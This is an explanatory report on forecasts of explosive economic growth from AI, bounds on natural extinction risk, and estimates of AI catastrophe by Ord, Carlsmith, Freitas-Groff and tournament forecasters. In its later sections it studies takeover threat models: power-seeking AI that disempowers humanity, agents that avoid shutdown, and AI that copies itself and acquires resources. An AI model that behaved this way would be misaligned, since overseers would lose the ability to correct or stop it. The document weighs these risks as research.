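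Other evidence for the link between population and ideas does not depend on ancient output. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by initial population. The chance of a random match is 1 in 120, but this figure overstates the evidence because Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which might explain part of the order without any effect of population on ideas.

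Bottlenecks are a more serious objection to the 30% figure. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues proposed a model in which every task is essential, so the tasks that are hardest to improve eventually limit the whole economy. Davidson compares this to making cheese sandwiches, where automating the bread and the cheese does not help much if people still have to assemble each sandwich by hand.

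Farming is an example of this in a whole economy. Productivity rose enormously, but people wanted only so much food, so farming became a small part of output. AI could have the same effect on office work while care, construction or energy supply limited growth. Davidson replies that growth could still be explosive for a time. Suppose half of all spending goes on automated goods, and their output grows by 60% a year. Total output then grows by at least 30% a year, until the automated goods become so cheap that they make up a much smaller share of spending. Firms could also reorganise work to avoid the tasks machines cannot do.

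Whether AI causes explosive growth depends heavily on which tasks it takes over. If machines do all the research but people still make the goods, growth may slow down again, because ideas are getting harder to find. One estimate Davidson cites implies that doubling research effort raises the level of technology by only about a quarter. If machines also make all the goods, including more machines, growth in these models keeps accelerating no matter how steeply the returns to research decline. Explosive growth therefore probably requires capable robots as well as AI that can write software and design experiments. Davidson expects AI that can do remote work to produce those robots quickly, but he does not argue for this in the report.

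Slow adoption and other bottlenecks could also delay or prevent explosive growth. Companies need time to reorganise, governments may restrict AI, and mines, power stations and physical experiments would take time even if AI planned them. Davidson points out that China's economy grew by 9.5% a year for four decades, and that explosive growth might need only one country willing to remove the obstacles. However, China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, and explosive growth of 30% a year would be about three times as fast. Davidson says he did very little research on bottlenecks, so his 25% for them is one of the least well-supported numbers in the calculation.

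Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and found that none decisively rules out a tenfold acceleration in growth once AI can broadly replace human labour. They also thought high confidence was unwarranted, because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI or how quickly the supply of land, energy and capital can grow. Their conclusion is close to Davidson's but offers only partly independent support, because one of their main arguments, that a workforce of AI systems would restore increasing returns, is also Davidson's.

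### What ordinary growth in 2026 rules out

Recent growth is strong evidence against Roodman's curve if taken literally. The curve reaches infinite output in 2047 and implies growth of nearly 9% in 2026, about three times the actual rate. A forecaster who relied on it should have abandoned it or moved the 2047 date decades later.

The same figures are very weak evidence on whether Davidson or the surveyed economists are right. Davidson expected ordinary growth until AI could replace most workers, and he thought the chance of that happening by 2080 was less than half. Suppose that, if explosive growth is coming by 2100, there was a 3% chance of seeing it in world output by 2026. The ordinary growth seen so far then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which lowers Davidson's probability of explosive growth from 30% to 29%.

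Productivity and investment figures could give an earlier warning. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether explosive growth is approaching, using measures such as productivity growth, wages and capital's share of income. In American data up to 2014, five tests showed no sign of it, and the other two showed trends that would lead to it only around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 because of these results, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

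A small rise in growth would be hard to interpret even now. Building data centres adds to output during construction, whether or not the AI systems inside them replace any workers. New technologies also often take decades to affect national statistics, so productivity growth of around 2% a year is compatible with both forecasts. Several years of growth above 5% per person in the richest countries would distinguish between them much better, because Davidson gives a 38% chance to a sustained period of world growth above that rate this century, while the economists' forecasts imply that one is unlikely.

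## From natural extinction rates to estimates of AI catastrophe above ten percent

Forecasters of explosive growth can draw on some past accelerations, but human extinction has never happened. The closest thing to a record is how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that time to calculate how high the risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes, diseases and other natural hazards could be.

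### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Their method assumes that extinction has the same small chance μ every year, which fits the fossil record of many kinds of species fairly well. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. To find the rate at which survival would have some chosen probability L, set e^(−μt) equal to L and solve:

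μ = ln(1/L)/t.

If L is one in a million, ln(1/L) is 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 years gives 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 14,000. A larger L or a longer record gives a tighter bound.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound, L = 1 in 10 | Yearly bound, L = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
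| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The one in a million is a likelihood ratio, meaning that survival is a million times less probable at a rate of 1 in 14,000 than at a negligible one. It is not the probability that the true rate is above 1 in 14,000. Someone who initially considered the high rate a thousand times more plausible than the negligible one would, after accounting for survival, consider it a thousand times less plausible. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can call the bound nearly certain without choosing a prior.

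The bound is less reassuring per century, since a yearly rate of 1 in 14,000 is about 1 in 140 per century, and 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870. The survival record of *Homo sapiens* alone can't establish a risk as low as 1 in 10,000 per century, the figure Ord uses in *The Precipice*. The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is 82% at that rate and 14% at 1 in 1,000 per century, so survival is only about six times as likely at the lower rate.

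Longer records support the lower figure. *Homo* has survived for two million years, which fits it well, although a genus can outlast its species, and *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out in that time. The highest mammal estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,600 per century. The typical lifespan of a human-like species, corrected for gaps in the fossil record, was about 970,000 years.

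### Can survivors trust their own record?

Only a species that has survived can use fossils to work out how long it has existed. If science takes a very long time to develop, every species that develops it will have a long record of survival, even if most others like it died out early. The record could therefore make the risk of extinction look lower than it is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step that humans must complete before they can study their own past, such as inventing language or writing. In their simplest model, this step has a constant chance of happening each year. Even if that chance is extremely small, the likelihood of a given extinction rate only changes from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The one-in-a-million bound moves from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the one-in-ten bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000.

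The effect is small because a high extinction rate would also make the survivors' record short. Suppose species like ours usually died out within 1,000 years and usually needed a million years to develop science. Nearly all of the few that developed science would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years rather than 200,000.

The objection holds only if science practically could not have developed early. In the most extreme model, science takes a fixed time τ, and the likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)). If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence, and an extinction rate above 1 in 10,000 a year is quite possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible because nearly every biological and cultural process involves some chance. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years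 before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing varied a lot, but it hardly shows that science could have arrived within a few thousand years.

Evidence from other species is more convincing, because their survival has little to do with whether humans became scientists. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. The largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time, so humans probably did not survive it by luck.

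The bound on natural extinction is therefore solid, but it applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not extend it to new technologies, which they suspect are more dangerous. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious yearly bound.

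### Ord's estimate of 1 in 10

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total natural risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000. He puts the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10, and the risk from all sources at 1 in 6. He also estimates the risk at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

These are risks of existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction and also a future in which people survive with no prospect of regaining control from AI. The 1 in 10 estimate therefore covers outcomes that the bound on natural extinction does not.

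Ord lists 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 in the same table, but he doesn't present them as a prior and a posterior. For AI, he starts from experts' overall view that there is about an even chance, within a century, of AI that outperforms people at almost every task. He then argues that it would be no great surprise if such systems took control of the future, especially as aligning them with human values looks very hard. His 1 in 10 estimate implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, and that conditional figure rests on his own judgement.

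He was right not to start from the natural rate. No advanced AI existed during the 200,000 years, so humanity was equally likely to survive them whether such AI brings a 10% risk of catastrophe or a 0.01% risk. The likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is therefore 1. Going from natural risk to AI risk changes the reference class, and evidence about asteroids cannot show whether the estimate for AI is too high.

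A record that includes the new danger is usually too short to help. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, so with L at 1 in 10, the same formula rules out only rates of nuclear extinction above 2.8% a year.

Past survival is still some evidence about how hard people are to kill. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. This makes extinction less likely if an AI disaster resembles a plague or a war. This difficulty is less reassuring if the AI systems are actively working against the survivors, and it is irrelevant if people lose control without dying.

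*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are not "completely objective" and are meant only to give the right order of magnitude. Taken literally, this means 1 in 10 could mean anything from about 3% to 30%.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord considers climate risk lower than in his earlier estimates, nuclear risk higher, and the picture for AI mixed. The leading AI systems of 2019 learned by playing to win games, and it was unclear how anyone could teach them human values. Language models, by contrast, are trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, and they are not inherently agents that pursue their own goals. However, the largest technology companies had begun racing one another, though governments had also started to take the danger seriously.

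Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved very far. With rounding this coarse, the AI risk could have doubled without changing the published figure. One of his reassuring points has also weakened because developers now routinely run language models as powerful agents on long software projects, which he expected would become possible.

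### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead divides one route to catastrophe into six steps. The route involves AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the six together.

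Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own estimates. The table includes those of Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
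| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% |

Only the first step has much connection with a base rate. Carlsmith based that estimate on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and several Open Philanthropy studies. The other figures are judgements about the technology and how people would respond to it.

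In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress cannot explain the whole increase, because even if the first step were certain, the product would be only 7.9% with the other steps unchanged. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step, or about routes that the six steps leave out. Modest increases, to 80% for the first step and 50% each for the third and fifth, would bring the product to 9.9%.

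Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an estimate too low. People are reluctant to give any step more than about 90%, and six steps at 90% multiply to only 53%. They may also fail to imagine how the world would look if the earlier steps had happened. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, that alone would suggest that people were bad at controlling it. And catastrophe could happen even if one of the six steps did not. Kokotajlo shared these worries and gave an overall estimate of 65%, well above the product of his own numbers.

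Carlsmith discusses all three problems and treats his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But he also gives two reasons to be suspicious of the argument as a whole: detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. He says he allowed for these doubts only "hazily".

Dividing the problem into steps showed where people disagreed but did not bring their estimates closer together. Half the reviewers gave 2% or less, while two gave 65% or more. In late 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to work for Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". This claim is broader than his 2021 estimate because it has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to the six steps.

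### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad's result is so low mainly because of the third and fifth steps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains much of the disagreement but gives no new probability. He criticizes the idea that, because power helps to achieve almost anything, almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to seek it.

He accepts that power is useful for most goals, but denies that most agents would therefore pursue it no matter what they had to sacrifice. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

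Thorstad thinks the usual evidence that training can produce the wrong goals isn't enough to support that conclusion. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He thinks more capable systems with broader training are less likely to make such mistakes. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

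That test shows that the model can identify the right answer, which few people now doubt, but it is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act during a long task when nobody is asking it about ethics. In 2024, Ord had already argued that the challenge was no longer giving AI systems enough information about ethics but "making them care". A power-seeking system would also have a reason to give the reassuring answer, as Thorstad himself acknowledges.

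His criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of simple environment, most ways of assigning values to outcomes make it best to avoid being shut down, because shutting down removes the agent's many remaining options. They define "most" by taking a set of values, rearranging them among the outcomes in every possible way, and counting the results.

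Thorstad objects that such a count doesn't show how likely training is to produce each arrangement. In his example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

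But Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that theorem. His fourth step requires only that some deployed systems seek power, so if companies deploy millions of AI agents, a small fraction could be enough. Thorstad's objection then applies more to the fifth step, because the well-behaved majority might help people stop the rest. Another reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to this balance of power.

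*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) replies to a separate paper in which Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable than many people think. That dispute has no bearing on how large the risk is.

If Thorstad is right, the main arguments that AI will seek power are weaker than their supporters believe. That wouldn't show that AI is safe. A reader who rejects the arguments should return to their earlier probability of catastrophe, and they need a reference class to estimate it.

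### Choosing past cases to compare with AI

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the most thorough search for a reference class. Freitas-Groff collected several classes and used each to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a more capable new species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
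| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Incidents involving existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The class of displaced species gives the highest average, and many people who worry about AI already use the comparison informally. Freitas-Groff (2023) cites an estimate that half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one intelligent species, and he knows of no other whose arrival drove another species to extinction. Averaging over the eight living great ape species reduces the rate from 50% to 6.3%, and averaging over about 450 primate species reduces it to 0.1%. The data on extinct animals are fairly good, but the result depends almost entirely on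 which animals count as intelligent newcomers.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. Also, unlike chimpanzees, who had no part in designing humans, people choose how to build and train AI. That should lower the estimate, but how much depends on how well people can control the result, which the reference class was supposed to help determine.

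Past inventions are the most natural reference class, since AI is an invention that many people find threatening. None has caused extinction, so the estimate depends on the prior and the number of inventions counted. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. His lowest estimate, 0.6%, corresponds to about 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.3%, to about seven broad categories. Splitting "weapons" into individual inventions would therefore lower the estimated risk from AI without any new information about AI. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also relied on past technologies, and most of the superforecasters gave estimates well below Ord's.

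Sceptics often prefer to use failed predictions of doom as the reference class. *On AI Doom* describes the argument that people have always feared some new technology would end the world, and none has. The post gives this argument some credit but questions whether past generations had well-reasoned fears of extinction. The class is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

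If people warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger is real, a new warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which gives little reason to raise an estimate and none to lower it. A long list of false alarms is therefore a good reason to give less weight to the number of worried experts, but it doesn't refute specific arguments about how developers train AI systems.

Freitas-Groff combines his classes in different ways and gets average probabilities of 0.03% to 4% that AGI will cause extinction by 2070, with extremes of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. These averages are a better starting point than the natural extinction rate, because the classes at least include new technologies and new competitors. They are also low enough that a forecaster would need further evidence about AI itself to give extinction a 10% chance.

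Ord and Carlsmith, however, were not estimating extinction alone. Freitas-Groff also estimates the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, and his averages are 16% to 26%. These figures aren't probabilities of catastrophe, since some of that control might be harmless or even welcome. He expects the existential risk to lie somewhere between them and his figures for extinction. An estimate of 10% falls in that range, so a forecaster could reach it from these reference classes without thinking extinction especially likely, if they expect AI to take a good deal of control and people to regret it.

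## How tournament forecasters argued from the record of past technologies

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tested whether people with very different estimates of extreme risks could persuade one another. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations show which base rates they used and why they adjusted them.

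### Design and results

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the final stage they read another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as for good forecasts.

Tournaments normally reward accurate forecasts, but the outcomes of forecasts about 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out this problem a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. This rewards people for understanding other people's views, which may or may not go with accuracy about the distant future.

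The table shows the median forecasts for AI that Rose Hadshar reported with the institute. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it reduces the population below 5,000.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
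| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the superforecasters gave a catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and the experts about 25%. These percentages are rough because medians from separate questions aren't necessarily consistent with each other.

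The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction. This was nearly 90 times their estimate for natural causes, so they had not simply carried over the record of natural disasters. It was also five times their estimate for nuclear weapons, though they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, with a 4% chance by 2100.

Forecasters who did well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately people predict others' forecasts, tended to give lower risks. In the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is only weak support for the low numbers, because the top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group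 whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

### Base rates in the written rationales

Each team summarized its members' arguments in a rationale. Forecasters who gave low probabilities of extinction relied heavily on how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, which no technology has come close to doing. One team thought the logistics made extinction very improbable under "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

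None of the teams that Hadshar quotes put a number on that base rate, although it can vary tenfold. Freitas-Groff's range for past inventions was 0.6% to 6.3%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that, on each of four extinction questions, between five and eight superforecasters gave a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could raise.

Failed predictions about AI were another popular reference class. One team mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims about impending AGI, and another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". But participants with higher forecasts could point to recent AI progress on specific tasks, which had been much faster than many experts predicted.

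The failed predictions were mostly about AGI, often decades ahead, while the recent forecasts that underestimated progress were about particular abilities. Correcting for the old errors makes an AGI forecast later, and correcting for the recent ones makes it earlier. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, could easily see why people who followed AI through headlines expected another round of hype. He thought the field had switched from overstating its progress to understating it, and accepted that such a quick switch is unusual.

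Members of a single team supplied both of the cases below about extinction from AI.

| | Case for a low forecast | Case for a high forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | Two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, so some people can survive almost anything | Ten years earlier, most researchers would have thought the AI systems of 2022 very unlikely |
| Facts about AI | Nobody has a reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because faster decisions would add risk and no benefit | New systems could write text and code, solve mathematics problems and create images, while safety research was falling behind |
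| Conclusion | AI is very unlikely to reduce the population below 5,000 | Only someone very sure of their theory of intelligence could say that general AI is far off |

The low and high cases are mostly about different questions, so someone could agree that general AI is close and still expect people in the Sahara to survive it. The low case also assumes that AI would have no reason to hunt down remote populations. The high case doesn't explain how general AI would kill billions of people, though other teams suggested engineered pathogens, nuclear war and, more unusually, an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding.

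The rationales don't show how much any of these facts changed a forecast. A survey after the tournament comes closer to showing this, because participants were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070.

| Median probability of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

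The top row differs from the tournament medians because only some participants answered the survey. When they assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled. The experts' estimate for 2100 was then six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. On a logarithmic scale, the assumption removes less than a fifth of the gap, so the two groups mostly disagreed about what AGI would do.

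Assuming AGI is developed, the superforecasters' 1% also falls in the lower part of the range that Freitas-Groff derived from past inventions. Their forecast is therefore a reasonable estimate from that reference class, if AGI belongs in it.

### Why months of debate changed little

Karger et al. (2023) found in *Forecasting existential risks* that participants' forecasts converged very little after they had exchanged millions of words, and called this the most puzzling scientific question the tournament raised. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

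Some participants blamed the format. McCluskey wrote that the debate lasted nearly three months but achieved little after the first couple of weeks, because it covered 59 questions and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. By the time experts and superforecasters debated each other, many participants had lost energy.

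Other participants complained about the quality of the forecasts. One remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future, and others who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. But another participant thought the later discussions were the best part of the tournament. These accounts come from the memories of a few people, and careless answers from a minority would have little effect on a median.

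The selection of experts probably affected the size of the gap. The organisers advertised for volunteers, including on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters then dropped out. The 3% median is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. It could still be a good estimate of the risk, since people may join a movement because they find its arguments convincing.

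The background material could also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and one commenter suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. A participant whose own estimate was 22% thought the material had kept forecasts lower, because people saw Ord's 10% as the extreme position and didn't want to go above it.

The wording of a question can greatly change the estimates of people who are not used to small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. That is a 750,000-fold drop, while the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters differ eightfold. The effect on both of these groups was presumably far smaller, because superforecasters handle small probabilities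 regularly and many experts already had a view on the risk. But a tenfold effect on the experts alone would be enough to explain the gap between the two groups.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They might also have done this because they expected AI to become dangerous only after it passed a certain level of ability. The same participants overestimated how worried the others were, which is better evidence for Karger and colleagues' explanation.

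### The 2023 attempt to find the source of the disagreement

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They found many of the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

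By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe included both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. Only one cited a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

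The sceptics and the concerned group started from different reference classes. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. They pointed to old technologies that had stayed in use despite predictions that they would disappear, and to self-driving cars, which could handle most driving long before they could handle all of it. One sceptic compared the concerned group's scenarios to the fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. The concerned group considered what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species reached their continent.

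Most sceptics took the record of slow change as a reason to expect danger later rather than never. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people. The concerned group expected most of that risk to fall before 2100.

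The sceptics' prediction of a long delay therefore needs as much support as their low probability. Slow adoption is well documented, but the examples are technologies that people had to learn, install and repair. AI that can do most cognitive work could presumably do some of those tasks itself. The sceptics replied that machines will take longer to master physical tasks, and that societies may choose not to use powerful AI widely even once it exists. They put the chance of that choice by 2100 at 20%, five times the concerned group's figure.

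Participants then looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened. The table gives group medians, to be compared with starting estimates of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

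| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
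| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

Each side would defer to the authorities it trusted. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic would not change their estimate if leading safety researchers became less worried. Faster American economic growth, popular apps written by AI and compulsory testing of AI systems would not have changed the median forecast on either side.

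Learning whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would do most to bring the two sides together, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of one sceptic at 0.2% and one concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find these abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If evaluators don't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The finding has a 22% chance when the pair's forecasts are combined, so the expected gap is about one point smaller than the original, a reduction of roughly 5%.

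Even that one point comes from averaging the two people's views. The concerned participant gave the finding a 31.5% chance. With that figure the expected gap does not shrink, because under Bayes' rule a consistent forecaster cannot expect future evidence to move their probability in a particular direction. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. The small expected movements therefore result partly from the starting numbers and don't show that either side was stubborn.

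### How the near-term AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
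|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. Their median date for AI winning olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030.

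These probabilities can be used as likelihoods to roughly test the two groups' views of AI progress. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. They were far from independent, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Treating them as a single result, and using each group's average probability, gives only about 2.5 to 1.

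Either ratio is a reason to trust the experts more on how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. The superforecasters' survey answers suggest that a reader who concludes from these results that AGI will certainly arrive by 2070, but otherwise agrees with the superforecasters, should raise the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to about 1%. If AGI arrives much earlier than 2070, more of the century is left for something to go wrong, and the figure might approach the 3% that the superforecasters gave for 2200. The AI experts' figure for 2100, assuming AGI, was 6%. The near-term errors therefore justify raising the superforecasters' estimate several-fold, but they don't justify adopting the experts' view of what AGI would do.

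The wider results give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts of long-run risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-run risks.

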